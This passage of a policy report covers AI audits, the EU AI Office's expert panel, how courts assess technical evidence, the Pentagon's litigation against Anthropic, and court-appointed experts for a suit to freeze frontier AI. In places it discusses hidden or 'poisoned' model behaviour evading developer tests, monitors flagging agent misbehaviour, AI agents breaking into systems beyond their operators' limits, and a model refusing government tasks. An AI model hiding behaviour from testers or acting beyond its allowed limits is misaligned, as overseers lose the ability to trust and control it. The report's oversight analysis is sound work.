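| AAL-2 | More secret information, less reliance on the company's word and a review of the whole organisation | Recommended soon for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions taken on trust | Not yet feasible |
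| AAL-4 | Enough evidence to rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

A label like this would be useful because two audits can reach the same verdict on very different evidence. METR's employee-like access at Anthropic looks like a step towards AAL-2. Audits are still far from the top level, which requires ruling out significant deception. An auditor at that level would have to be able to find evidence like the Boeing test pilot's ten-second response, even in a company determined to hide it.

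Brundage and colleagues would also have an audit's conclusions expire when an important assumption behind them stops being true. This would help with the Illinois law, because a yearly audit is slow for this industry. At the pace of Anthropic's recent Mythos releases, five versions could come out between audits. Brundage and colleagues suggest occasional deep reviews of things that change slowly, such as management and safety culture; extra reviews after a major release or incident; and automated monitoring of the rest.

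To keep auditors independent, they propose that auditors disclose their financial ties, that people wait before moving between auditors and developers, and that a new body supervise the auditors, modeled on the board that has overseen the auditors of American public companies since the accounting scandals of the early 2000s. They also call for urgent work on making auditors less dependent on the companies they audit, but don't say which payment model would be best. The Gujarat experiment suggests that reducing this dependence deserves priority, since auditors there were already certified, rotated and threatened with punishment when 29% of their audits were false.

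Several of the co-authors work for organisations that test or audit AI, including METR and Apollo Research, and would probably gain from a larger market for this work. The proposal still deserves consideration, but a government should get advice on the rules from people who won't be bidding for the work.

### The AI Office's panel and contractors

The European Commission could get such advice from its Scientific Panel. On 1 June, the Commission announced in *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) that it had appointed 60 independent experts for two-year terms. They advise the AI Office and national authorities on general-purpose models, including large-scale risks and evaluation methods. A separate Advisory Forum includes industry representatives and covers the whole AI Act.

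Under the Act, the panel can also formally warn the AI Office that a model appears to pose a concrete risk across the EU, and such a warning can lead to an official evaluation. But the panel cannot demand a developer's documents itself and has to ask the Commission to request them, so it may struggle to investigate a danger that the Commission hasn't noticed.

The panel has sixty experts and the safety unit has 38 staff, but the panel's members have other jobs. If each gave ten days a year, they would provide 600 days of work, less than three full-time staff would. METR spent half a person-year on one question about Anthropic. At that rate, the panel could answer five or six questions a year if it did nothing else. The panel would probably be more useful for judging whether a test method is sound or reading a disputed safety case.

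The regulator can also overrule a panel. In November 2020, advisers to the US Food and Drug Administration considered the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab. Ten of the 11 who voted said that one positive trial was not enough to serve as the main evidence that the drug worked, and the other was uncertain. The agency approved the drug seven months later, and three advisers resigned. Because the vote was public, outsiders knew that the agency had gone against its experts. A panel that advised the AI Office in private would put less pressure on the office to follow its advice.

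The AI Office uses contractors for hands-on testing. In 2025 the Commission invited bids for about €9 million of technical help with AI safety, mostly divided by type of risk. The Commission chooses and pays the contractors, so a developer can't replace one whose findings it dislikes. Since August the Commission has been able to demand the access the contractors need.

Stein and colleagues would probably approve of this arrangement for the most sensitive tests, though they warn that public tendering is inflexible. A contractor hired to study one risk may not be available when an incident involves a different one. The AI Office also needs someone who can judge the contractor's work. If the office has only one or two biologists, it could borrow an idea from Gujarat and have a second contractor repeat a random sample of the first one's biology tests without warning.

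## How judges decide which technical evidence to trust

A judge can meet a technical claim about AI in two situations. In a trial, each side brings experts, and the judge decides which of them the court will hear. When someone challenges a regulator's decision, the regulator has usually made the technical finding already, and the judge decides whether it did so lawfully, which the judge can do without deciding whether the finding is true.

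### Which experts a court will hear

American federal courts take their approach from *Daubert v. Merrell Dow*, a 1993 Supreme Court case about whether a drug for morning sickness caused birth defects. Before then, many courts admitted a scientific method if specialists generally accepted it. *Court-Appointed Expert Panels* (Reisinger, 1998) quotes the version of Rule 702, the federal rule on experts, then in force, which let a qualified expert testify if specialised knowledge would help the judge or jury.

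The Supreme Court told trial judges to act as gatekeepers and check that an expert's method is reliable. It suggested five questions:

- Can anyone test the theory or technique, and has anyone done so?
- Have other specialists reviewed it, for example before publication?
- How often does it give the wrong answer?
- Are there standards for how to use it?
- Do specialists generally accept it?

These are guidelines, and a judge can give more weight to some than to others. In 1999 the Court extended the gatekeeping duty to engineers and other technical experts, which means the duty would also cover people who test AI models.

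Since December 2023, Rule 702 has required the party offering an expert to show that, more likely than not, the testimony will help, rests on sufficient facts or data, and comes from reliable methods reliably applied to the case. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) explains that many courts had been leaving these questions to the jury, as if they affected only how much weight the evidence deserved.

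Suppose an attacker uses an AI model to break into a hospital's network, and the hospital sues the developer. The developer's head of safeguards wants to testify that the company's classifiers block more than 99% of dangerous requests. The figure comes from an unpublished internal test in which hired attackers made 5,000 attempts and 40 succeeded. A judge might work through the rule like this:

1. *Is the witness qualified?* Several years of running such tests would probably be enough. The hospital's lawyers can tell the jury that the witness works for the developer.
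2. *Will the testimony help?* Yes, if the jury has to decide whether the safeguards were adequate.
3. *Are there enough data?* The number 5,000 sounds large. But if ten people each tried 500 variations of one idea, the test is weak evidence about any other kind of attack.
4. *Is the method reliable?* The judge would want to know who decided whether an attempt had succeeded, how often they were wrong, and whether a second team had repeated the test.
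5. *Does it fit this case?* The developer may have tested a different version of the model, or left out the method that the attacker used.

An unpublished test could still be admitted, since the Supreme Court said in *Daubert* that publication is relevant but not essential. When the case returned to the appeals court, the judges considered whether the experts had done their research before the lawsuit or specifically for it. A test that the developer ran before releasing the model would therefore look more reliable than one it ran after the hospital sued.

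Secrecy is a bigger problem. Under federal procedure, an expert hired to testify must disclose the facts and data behind an opinion, and the hospital could also demand the records containing them directly from the developer. The developer could ask for a confidentiality order, but if it refused to hand over the records at all, the judge could exclude the testimony.

The judge might well admit the 99% figure but bar the witness from saying that the model was safe. The committee that drafted the 2023 amendment was worried about experts who claim more than their methods support. The 99% figure falls well short of showing that the model was safe, because a universal jailbreak could still get past the classifiers.

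### Evidence that a machine produced

The developer might instead have an AI model grade the 5,000 attempts and have the results presented by an engineer who only ran the program. Rule 702 does not clearly apply to that engineer, who offers no expert opinion. The federal committee on evidence has drafted a new Rule 707 to cover such cases.

UIC Law Library's *Proposed New FRE 707* reproduces the rule's original wording, which required "machine-generated evidence" offered without an expert to meet the standards of Rule 702, with an exception for basic scientific instruments. In May 2025 the committee voted 8–1 to publish this version for comment, with the Justice Department dissenting, according to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. Most commenters thought the term too broad.

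By May 2026 the committee had a new draft that covers only AI and would normally require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced its result. The committee decided not to publish it yet and to consult technology specialists at its autumn meeting. According to Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026), no version could take effect for more than three years.

Judges can already use the questions in the committee's draft guidance. They include whether anyone independent of the developer has evaluated the system, whether those evaluators and the opposing party have access to it, what records it keeps, and whether someone can reproduce its output. If nobody can explain how the system reached a result, the judge should usually exclude that result, although studies showing a low error rate can make up for the missing explanation. A developer that used its own unexamined model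 to grade its own safety test would struggle to answer most of these questions.

England has no close equivalent of *Daubert* in civil cases. A party needs the court's permission to call an expert, and the expert's duty to the court overrides any duty to the client. Judges usually decide civil cases without a jury, so they have less reason to exclude weak evidence and can instead give it little weight. In 2011 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, proposed a statutory reliability test for criminal trials. The government rejected the statute, but the courts' practice directions now list similar factors, including the quality of the data and the margin of error. An English judge would probably let the developer's head of safeguards testify, and the lawyers would argue about how much the 99% figure proved.

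### How well judges assess methods and numbers

Some Supreme Court justices doubted that judges could evaluate scientific evidence. *Judges Cooperating with Scientists* (Hess, 2001) notes that Chief Justice William Rehnquist thought scientific validity and peer review were outside judges' expertise, and that Justice Stephen Breyer later pointed out that judges have no scientific training.

For *Asking the Gatekeepers*, Gatowski, Dobbin and colleagues (2001) surveyed 400 US state trial judges. Most supported the judge's role as gatekeeper for scientific evidence, but only 5% clearly understood falsifiability, the idea that a scientific claim must be open to disproof, and only 4% error rates. They understood peer review and general acceptance much better, and a judge can check both without understanding the method itself.

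The survey may understate how well judges evaluate evidence in court. A judge who can't explain falsifiability in a telephone interview can still ask whether anyone has tested a claim, and will have read both sides' arguments before ruling. A better test is whether judges notice that a study is bad.

In *The Effects of Peer Review and Evidence Quality on Judge Evaluations of Psychological Science*, Kovera and McAuliff (2000) tested whether flaws in a study affect judges' decisions to admit it as evidence. They described a sexual harassment case to 144 Florida judges, along with a study that an expert wanted to present. Some judges read about a sound study. Others read about one that had no control group, had a second difference between the groups that could explain the result, or had an experimenter who knew which group each participant was in. The researchers also varied whether the study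 had passed peer review. Neither the flaws nor peer review had a detectable effect on whether the judges would admit the evidence. Only about 36 judges saw each version of the study, so the experiment could have missed a small effect, but it should have detected a large one if most judges had noticed the missing control group.

The same mistake would matter in a bioweapon uplift trial, which can't show how much a model helps without a control group.

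Judges also make mistakes with probabilities. In *Inside the Judicial Mind*, Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich (2001) asked federal magistrate judges how likely it was that warehouse workers had carelessly secured a barrel that broke loose. In the problem, workers secured barrels carelessly once in every 1,000 times. A carelessly secured barrel broke loose 90% of the time, and a properly secured one 1% of the time.

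Out of 100,000 barrels, the workers would secure 100 carelessly, and 90 of those would break loose. Of the 99,900 they secured properly, 999 would also break loose. The chance that a loose barrel had been secured carelessly is therefore 90 out of 1,089, or about 8%. About 40% of the judges chose the correct range, 0–25%, but roughly as many chose 76–100%. A court would face the same calculation if a developer's monitor flagged an AI agent for misbehaving. If misbehaviour is rare, most flags could be false alarms even when the monitor is quite accurate.

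More recent work is also discouraging. Chorn and Kovera (2019) varied the reliability and validity of the psychological test behind an expert's evidence and found that this did not influence the decisions of judges, attorneys or mock jurors about that evidence.

Training judges in research methods might help them exclude bad science, but there seems to be no published randomised trial that tested this. The closest evidence comes from economics. Baye and Wright (2011), in *Is Antitrust Too Complicated for Generalist Judges?*, examined American competition cases from 1996 to 2006. The losing side was less likely to appeal decisions by judges who had taken a basic economics course, which suggests that those judges made better decisions. But judges chose whether to take the course, and appeals are only a rough measure of mistakes.

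Training can also influence judges in ways that have little to do with accuracy. Ash, Chen and Naidu (2022), in *Ideas Have Consequences*, studied a short economics course that about 40% of federal judges had attended by 1990. Afterwards, those judges ruled against regulators more often and imposed longer prison sentences. If courts offered judges a course on AI evaluation, who taught it would matter a great deal, and developers probably shouldn't pay for it.

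### Whether opposing lawyers catch the errors

Judges can rely on the opposing side to find some of the mistakes in technical evidence. The Supreme Court said in *Daubert* that cross-examination and contrary evidence were the usual ways to attack weak testimony, and Hess found that judges generally prefer these methods to appointing a neutral expert. A lawyer who knows nothing about classifiers can hire someone who does, just as the people suing Toyota hired Michael Barr to read its source code.

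This is a good answer when both sides have money, access and competent experts. A lawyer without an expert may be no better than the judge at spotting a flawed study, as Chorn and Kovera's results suggest. Even when the lawyer has an expert, the other side may hold the records that would show the flaw. Both problems arose in the British Post Office cases.

### The Post Office and Horizon

Between 1999 and 2015, courts in the United Kingdom convicted more than 900 people who ran or worked in post office branches, because an accounting system called Horizon showed money missing. The Post Office itself prosecuted about 700 of them. Fujitsu supplied Horizon, which had faults that could create false shortfalls.

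Until 2000, prosecutors in England and Wales who relied on a computer record had to show that the computer had been working properly. The Law Commission thought this impractical, and Parliament repealed the requirement. Courts then returned to an older presumption that a machine was working unless there was evidence that it wasn't. A defendant therefore needed evidence of a fault, but in the Horizon cases the Post Office and Fujitsu had the records of the system's faults.

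Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey, went on trial in 2010 over a shortfall of about £74,000. Unlike most defendants, she had an expert, Charles McLachlan. He could suggest ways Horizon might have failed, but he did not get all the data he needed to check them. A Fujitsu engineer, Gareth Jenkins, gave evidence for the prosecution. The jury convicted Misra, who was pregnant when the judge sentenced her to 15 months in prison.

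Nine years later, Horizon got a proper examination in the civil case of *Bates v Post Office*, brought by 555 people who had run branches. The judge, Peter Fraser, had long experience of technology disputes. This time the experts on both sides could read Fujitsu's log of known errors, which the Post Office had at first resisted disclosing, and a large archive of engineers' fault reports. In a joint statement, the experts listed 29 possible bugs. Fraser went through them one at a time in a technical appendix, comparing what the experts said with what Fujitsu's engineers had written when the problems occurred.

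The Post Office's expert, Robert Worden, also offered a statistical argument. He estimated how much money the known bugs could have affected, spread that amount over about three million monthly branch accounts, and concluded that bugs could explain only a tiny part of the claimants' losses. Fraser rejected the calculation because the evidence did not support its assumptions. One weakness is clear without much mathematics. A bug that is rare across the whole network can still affect one branch repeatedly.

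In December 2019 he ruled that the version of Horizon in use until 2010 was "not remotely robust". He also found that Fujitsu staff could change a branch's accounts without the person running the branch knowing, which the Post Office had denied for years.

*Bates* shows that a judge can assess complicated software without reading the code if both experts can see the engineers' records. But this took a specialist judge, months of hearings and a group of claimants large enough to attract outside funding. The Post Office settled for £57.75 million, of which about £46 million went on legal and funding costs. A person accused based on an AI company's logs would rarely have that kind of backing.

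The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in 2021, including Misra's, and in 2024 Parliament passed a law that quashed hundreds more. That law did not change the presumption about computers. In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on how to reform it, including how to treat complex software differently from simple devices such as breathalysers. The American draft of Rule 707 would instead require the party that offers an AI result to prove it reliable.

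### When a judge reviews a regulator's decision

American judges reviewing a regulator's technical decision usually ask whether it was "arbitrary and capricious" rather than redo the technical work. The Supreme Court explained this standard in a 1983 case about airbags. A decision fails if the agency relied on factors Congress did not intend it to consider, ignored an important part of the problem, gave an explanation that contradicts the evidence, or reached a conclusion too implausible to be a product of expertise. Judges normally look only at the evidence the agency had when it decided.

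Courts defer most when an agency makes a scientific prediction in its own field. In another case from 1983, the Supreme Court let the Nuclear Regulatory Commission assume that buried nuclear waste would not leak. The justices needed to find only that the commission had considered the uncertainty and explained its choice, not that the assumption was true.

Until 2024, courts also deferred to agencies on the law. Under a doctrine called *Chevron*, a judge accepted an agency's reading of an unclear statute if it was reasonable. In *Loper Bright v. Raimondo*, the Supreme Court overturned this and told judges to interpret statutes themselves. The Court left deference on facts in place, and in 2025 it insisted on substantial deference in a case about environmental reviews. Congress can still explicitly give an agency discretion, and the judge then mainly checks that the agency has stayed within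 the limits of that discretion.

Suppose Congress banned the release of any model that posed an "unreasonable risk of catastrophe", and an agency blocked a model because it had completed a simulated attack on a company network. After *Loper Bright*, a judge would decide what "unreasonable risk" means. The agency would decide whether success in the simulation predicted success against a real company. The judge would uphold that finding if the agency had explained its reasoning, including why it didn't matter that the simulated network had no defenders.

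Many disputes will not separate cleanly into questions of fact and questions of law. A company that can't win on the facts may argue that the agency has misread the statute, because the judge won't defer to the agency's reading.

Deference also protects regulators who are too lenient. If the agency had approved the model and a campaign group sued, the judge would defer to the approval about as much. A court that defers will uphold quite a few unsound findings, so a ruling that upholds a finding is only weak evidence that the finding is true.

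The EU's courts take a similar approach to complex technical judgements, mostly looking for clear errors. But the AI Act gives them full power to review fines, so they could reduce or cancel one that the Commission imposed on a developer.

### The Pentagon's case against Anthropic

Two American courts have reviewed a claim about a developer's influence over its own models, and reached opposite results. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In March 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth formally designated the company a supply chain risk. The Pentagon used two statutes, and a different court reviews decisions under each.

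Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, set out the government's reasons for the first designation in a four-page memo. He warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. In the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Rita Lin compared this warning with the evidence. Anthropic had submitted a technical declaration that it could not access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had deployed it, and the government offered nothing to contradict this.

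The government then changed its argument. In a 17 March declaration, Michael said Anthropic's leaders were reasonably likely to alter or shut off Claude. A week later he discussed only the risk from new versions, and the government eventually told the court that its real concern was a "poisoned" update. Lin replied that the Pentagon tests every new model before use, and that the record contained no explanation of why those tests would be inadequate.

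She also considered who had made the assessment. Pentagon rules required the assessment to come from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael had written it while he was negotiating the contract with Anthropic. The day after the designation, he emailed the company that they were "very close" to a deal. On 27 August Lin ruled that the designation was arbitrary, did not fit the statute and was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism.

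Four weeks later, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit appeals court upheld the designation under the second statute by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had "ample support" for its conclusion.

| | California court | D.C. Circuit majority |
|---|---|---|
| Legal definition of the risk | An "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" may sabotage or otherwise manipulate one |
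| Anthropic's influence over Claude | It cannot change a model after deployment | It builds restrictions into the model beforehand |
| Past refusals | A health agency was using the commercial version, and Anthropic helped to fix the problem | The restrictions had stopped tasks for government users more than once |
| A question about a military operation | An executive asked about it, and the company then confirmed that it had no objection | The dispute left the Pentagon unsure that Claude would work as needed |

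The judges had much of the same information but were answering different questions. Lin looked for a reason to think that Anthropic would secretly sabotage its model, and found none. The D.C. Circuit applied a broader definition, which the majority considered met because Claude might not do what the military wanted. Anthropic openly says it trains Claude to refuse some tasks, so that point needed little technical proof.

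At the hearing in May, the judges in the majority had also stressed how hard AI models are to understand. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reported that Katsas was willing to set aside the claim about a real-time kill switch because the model would still be unpredictable. Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. This is a weak reason to single out Anthropic, because every frontier model is unpredictable, and in the California case the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than other black-box models. The government's lawyer told the D.C. Circuit that the main issue was trust.

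The third judge, Karen Henderson, dissented. At the hearing she had called Hegseth's decision a "spectacular overreach" and said she saw no evidence of malice by Anthropic. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary in key parts of its ruling when Congress's own words point to a different kind of threat.

Neither ruling settled the hardest technical question, whether the Pentagon's tests would catch a behaviour that a developer had deliberately hidden in a new model. Lin was entitled to hold the government to the reasons it gave, but her ruling doesn't show that the tests would work. METR's criticism of Anthropic's own audits suggests that testers could miss a hidden behaviour if it were rare or subtle. A court would need evidence about how the Pentagon tests its models to judge whether it would catch one, and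 the government had put none in the record.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not announced a decision by 20 November, when Morse predicted that it would probably agree, since it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). Until the court acts, the designation under the second statute stands, even though a judge has struck down the one under the first.

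## Appointing neutral experts in court

When the two sides' experts contradict each other, or neither side has presented the important evidence, a trial judge can appoint an expert who works for neither side. A judge reviewing a regulator's decision can rarely do this, because such reviews normally use only the evidence the agency had. A neutral expert therefore probably would not have helped the D.C. Circuit decide whether the Pentagon's tests could catch a hidden behaviour in Claude, but could help a trial court with a very similar question.

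### What a judge can ask for

American federal judges can appoint a neutral expert witness, a technical adviser or a special master. They can also question the parties' own experts together.

| | Expert under Rule 706 | Technical adviser | Special master | Parties' experts questioned together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses | The judge, sometimes from the parties' suggestions | The judge | The judge, after hearing the parties | Each party picks its own |
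| Who pays | Usually the parties, in shares the judge sets | Usually the parties | The parties, or a fund the court controls | Each party pays its own |
| Can the parties question them? | Yes, before and during the trial | Only if the judge allows it | Not normally, but they can object to the master's findings | Yes, and the experts can question one another |
| What the judge can delegate | Investigating and giving evidence | Explaining the subject | Managing disputes and sometimes recommending findings of fact | Nothing |

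Federal Rule of Evidence 706, reproduced in Justia's *Rule 706*, lets a judge appoint any expert who agrees to serve. The expert must report any findings to the parties, and either side can question the expert under oath before trial and in court. Both sides can still call their own experts.

A technical adviser explains the subject to the judge and gives no evidence. The parties have no right to question the adviser and may never learn what the adviser told the judge. A federal appeals court wrote in 1988 that such appointments should be "hen's teeth rare".

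A special master does part of the judge's work, such as settling arguments over which documents a company must hand over. A judge cannot let a special master decide the central questions of a case unless the parties agree. In 1997 a federal judge referred much of a dispute between the Justice Department and Microsoft to Lawrence Lessig, a law professor who specialised in technology. The D.C. Circuit cancelled the referral the next year because Microsoft had not agreed to it.

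Australian courts developed the practice of questioning both sides' experts together, and English courts have adopted it. The experts first write a joint statement of where they agree and disagree, as those in the Horizon case did. They then give evidence side by side while the judge leads the discussion. If one expert makes a weak claim, the judge can ask the other about it immediately instead of waiting days for the other side's turn.

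An expert who testifies seems much better than a private adviser for settling a disputed fact about an AI model, because the parties can expose the expert's mistakes. An adviser is better suited to teaching a judge what a classifier is before the arguments start.

### Courts that normally choose the expert

In German civil cases the court normally chooses the expert. It can ask the parties for names, and if they agree on someone, it must appoint that person. The judge writes the questions and directs the expert's work. The parties can object to an expert for bias on the same grounds they could object to a judge, and can question the expert about the written report. A party may also hire its own expert, but the court treats that expert's report as part of the party's argument.

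One side usually pays an advance for the expert, and the losing side eventually bears the cost. The expert earns an hourly rate set by statute, so neither side can offer more for a favorable answer.

German courts can also draw on experts whom chambers of commerce and other bodies have certified in particular fields. A certified expert generally has a duty to accept an appointment, whereas an American expert can refuse. A chamber can easily suggest someone to examine a leaking roof or a failed software project, but it would probably struggle to find someone for a frontier AI model.

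The German system still depends on courts choosing experts well. Germany tightened its rules in 2016 because of concerns about experts' neutrality and the quality of their reports. The law now expressly allows, but does not require, courts to hear the parties before naming an expert. It also requires experts to promptly disclose anything that could cast doubt on their impartiality.

### Why American judges rarely appoint experts

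The best figures on American practice are old. In January 1988, Cecil and Willging surveyed all 537 active federal trial judges for the Federal Judicial Center, the research body of the federal courts, and 431 replied (*Court-Appointed Experts*, 1993). Only 86, or 20%, had ever appointed an expert under Rule 706, and 45 of those had done so just once. Those 86 judges had made about 225 appointments in total. For comparison, federal courts finished more than 9,000 civil cases during or after a trial in a single year around that time.

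The judges did not dislike the idea. Of the 385 who answered the question, 87% thought such experts could help in at least some kinds of case. Cecil and Willging then asked 81 judges, including 63 who had made appointments, why so few experts were appointed. Judges could give more than one reason:

| Reason | Judges |
|---|---|
| Few cases need such unusual help | 50 |
| Respect for the system in which each side presents its own case | 39 |
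| Hard to find a suitable neutral expert | 14 |
| Hard to arrange payment | 14 |
| The judge notices the need too late | 13 |
| Judges do not know the procedure | 11 |

The need for a neutral expert often becomes clear only when the trial is about to start. Lawyers could raise it earlier but seldom do. Judges were the first to suggest appointing one in 54 of 61 cases.

Only 6 of 66 judges who had appointed an expert reported trouble finding one. But the 66 do not include judges who searched and gave up, and in 29 of the 66 appointments the judge found the expert through personal or professional contacts. One judge asked his wife, who worked in the field, to suggest candidates. This approach could produce a competent expert, but a judge's contacts are unlikely to include someone who can test a frontier model, and the losing side could easily object to the judge's connection to the expert.

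No comparable newer count seems to exist. Cecil later said that appointments were still rare but "increasing somewhat", according to CancerNetwork's *Judges Urged Appoint Their Own Expert Witnesses*. A legal handbook's *Chapter 5 Court-Appointed Experts Under Fed. R. Evid. 706* reports growing use in bankruptcy cases but continued reluctance elsewhere. Sidak (2013), in *Court-Appointed Neutral Economic Experts*, argues for many more appointments and cites Justice Stephen Breyer and Judge Richard Posner in support.

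### How often the expert's view prevails

In the 1993 study, 51 of 58 judges reported that the disputed issue was resolved consistently with the expert's advice. Only two reported that it was not. In the other five cases, the expert had only explained the issues, or the judge had combined the expert's information with other evidence.

These figures do not show that the experts changed 51 results. Judges had often appointed an expert because the evidence was evenly balanced or because one side had none, so almost any credible evidence would have decided the case. Twenty-one of the 51 judges volunteered that the expert's opinion was not the only factor, or even the main one. In an experiment that Cecil and Willging cite, mock jurors gave a court-appointed expert no more weight than a party's expert.

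A judge who appoints an expert will probably agree with them, so the court will be wrong on technical questions about as often as the expert is.

One case from the study shows how a good appointment can help. Opponents of a planned school for disabled children said the site was on an earthquake fault. Excellent experts on both sides contradicted each other, and the defendants had refused to allow tests that might have settled the matter. The judge could have ruled that the opponents had failed to prove their claim, but was unwilling to decide a question of children's safety that way. After the trial, the judge reopened the case and appointed an expert, who recommended specific tests. The court ordered the tests, which ruled out the danger, and the judge refused to stop the construction.

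In an AI case, too, a neutral expert may help most by identifying a missing test that the judge can order.

### The breast implant panels

In the 1990s, tens of thousands of American women sued the makers of silicone breast implants, many of them claiming that leaking silicone had caused diseases of the immune system and connective tissue. Two federal judges appointed scientists to help assess that claim. *Neutral Science Panels* (Hooper, Cecil and Willging, 2001) compared the results.

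| | Oregon | National panel |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | Robert Jones | Sam Pointer |
| Role of the scientists | Technical advisers | Experts under Rule 706 |
| Cases | about 70 | about 27,000 |
| Time | about 4 months | about 3 years |
| Cost | about $76,000 | about $2.1 million |

The Oregon panel was faster and cheaper in total, but it cost more than $1,000 per case, compared with about $80 for the national panel. An expensive panel can be good value if many courts use its work.

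To choose the national panel, a separate panel of six people, including a law professor, a mathematician and several doctors, telephoned hundreds of scientists over six months. The selectors wanted active researchers with no significant ties to the companies and no fixed position on implants. They spent more than 100 hours searching databases for conflicts of interest.

The most useful tool was a form on which candidates had to certify that they had no conflicts of interest. One candidate had said by phone that he had none, but when given the form, he declined to sign and disclosed that he had testified for one of the defendants six months earlier for a five-figure fee.

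Pointer appointed an immunologist, an epidemiologist, a rheumatologist and a toxicologist in August and September 1996. All four had turned the job down at least once. The selectors had told candidates to expect four to six hours of work a week for about a year. But the parties then submitted more than 2,000 documents, and the panel didn't finish its report until November 1998. Most of the panel thought firmer deadlines could have kept the process to a year.

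The scientists found no good evidence that implants caused the diseases. Lawyers questioned them in February 1999 and again on video over eight days in April, so that courts across the country could use the testimony. The panel itself cost about $940,000, of which the federal courts paid $734,000. The companies and the women suing them paid more than $1.1 million for lawyers to represent the scientists.

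Despite the careful screening, a dispute arose when a member serving on the panel asked a defendant for money to support a conference on an unrelated subject. Members were supposed to report such changes to the selectors, according to the form, but the selectors had already disbanded. Pointer found no bias and kept the report, but let the women's lawyers question the scientist at length about the request.

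Because of the report, claims for these diseases lost much of their value, although cases kept settling at about the same rate. Judges cited the report when they excluded experts who blamed implants for such diseases. In one Washington case, the judge kept the panel's findings from the jury, which awarded $10 million. The judge then overturned the award for lack of reliable scientific evidence. Later reviews by independent scientists agreed with both panels, which is the best evidence that the panels were right.

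Diana Zuckerman of the Institute for Women's Policy Research told reporters that the panel could have reached no other conclusion from the published research, but that this research was "only a little bit of the story", according to California Healthline's *Silicone Implants*. A panel that mainly reads published studies cannot find a danger that nobody has studied. This criticism matters a great deal for frontier AI because much of the important evidence is unpublished and belongs to the defendants.

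### A suit to stop frontier development

On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and three other nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. They want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). The complaint relies on recent cyberattacks by AI agents and the companies' own warnings about the technology.

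Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the nonprofits are suing under California's Unfair Competition Law. They describe five practices as unlawful, including superintelligence development and recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build more capable AI. No defendant had filed a response by 13 November.

Much of the case is purely legal. The judge must decide whether the nonprofits have lost money or property, as the statute requires, and which law the companies have allegedly broken. The case could fail on either point before anyone needs an expert.

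If the case survives, Rule 706 won't apply unless it moves to federal court, but California's rules are similar. Public.Law's *Evidence Code section 730* lets the judge appoint experts to investigate, report and testify. The parties pay in shares the judge sets, according to FindLaw's *California Code, Evidence Code*, and both sides can question the expert. A judge would decide this kind of claim without a jury.

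The judge should not ask an expert whether frontier AI is too dangerous to develop. The answer depends partly on how much risk people should accept and what the law forbids, which the judge has to decide. The judge could ask narrower questions:

1. *Incidents.* In the past 12 months, how often did each company's AI agents act outside the limits their operators had set? What did they reach, how long did the company take to notice, and how serious was the harm?
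2. *Safeguards.* Can a skilled attacker with 100 hours and an ordinary account get the company's best public model to help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon?
3. *Ability.* With the safeguards off, how much does that model help a person with an undergraduate science degree, compared with the same person using the internet without it?
4. *Self-improvement.* Which steps in building its next model has the company handed over to AI, and who checks the results?
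5. *Remedies.* Which of the incidents would better isolation, monitoring or outside testing have prevented, without a halt to development?

The expert should say what evidence would change each answer and whether competent specialists could reasonably disagree with it. Pointer also asked his panel about reasonable disagreement. The question about remedies may matter most, because a judge who finds a real danger still has to choose between a freeze and something less drastic.

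Both sides should comment on the questions for the experts before the judge finalizes them. The Oregon advisers complained that their instructions were unclear and kept changing. They had particular trouble with being asked to judge the soundness of a method separately from that of its conclusions, which scientists tend to judge together.

### How long the work would take

Studying five questions about each of five companies would take 25 separate investigations. METR needed about half a person-year to study one question about Anthropic. At that rate, all 25 would take more than 12 person-years.

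The judge could start with the questions about incidents and safeguards, and with OpenAI and Anthropic, whose agents have already broken into other organisations' systems. Those four investigations would take about two person-years. Three experts working half-time, with three full-time assistants, could do them in 22 weeks:

| Weeks | Step |
|---|---|
| 1–8 | The parties suggest experts and questions, and the court screens candidates and hears objections |
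| 9 | The judge issues a written order covering the questions, access, budget and secrecy |
| 10–25 | The experts read records, interview staff and run tests |
| 26 | Both sides receive a preliminary report |
| 27–31 | The parties' experts reply, and the neutral experts check the newest models and finish their report |
| 32–34 | Lawyers question the experts under oath |
| 35–36 | The judge questions the neutral and the parties' experts together in court |

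The order should list the logs, internal incident reports and model versions that the companies must provide, and forbid the companies to watch the experts' tests. A referee, California's version of a special master, could settle arguments over access quickly so that the judge doesn't have to. The experts should also have a named person to ask about new conflicts of interest, someone Pointer's panel didn't have.

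Thirty-six weeks is fast for a court, but Anthropic could release three new model versions in that time at its recent pace, so the experts need to check the newest models before finishing their work. If the nonprofits asked for an emergency order, the judge would have to rule on much less evidence.

### Finding someone without ties

The most difficult step is finding someone who understands frontier models and has no pay, shares or research access from a developer.

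| Where the judge might look | Likely problem |
|---|---|
| Current and former developer staff | Pay or shares |
| University AI researchers | Grants, free computing credits, early access to models, or students who hope for jobs at a developer |
| Private testing companies | Developers are their customers |
| METR | Anthropic gives it valuable access and could withdraw it |
| AISI and CAISSI | They depend on developers' voluntary cooperation |
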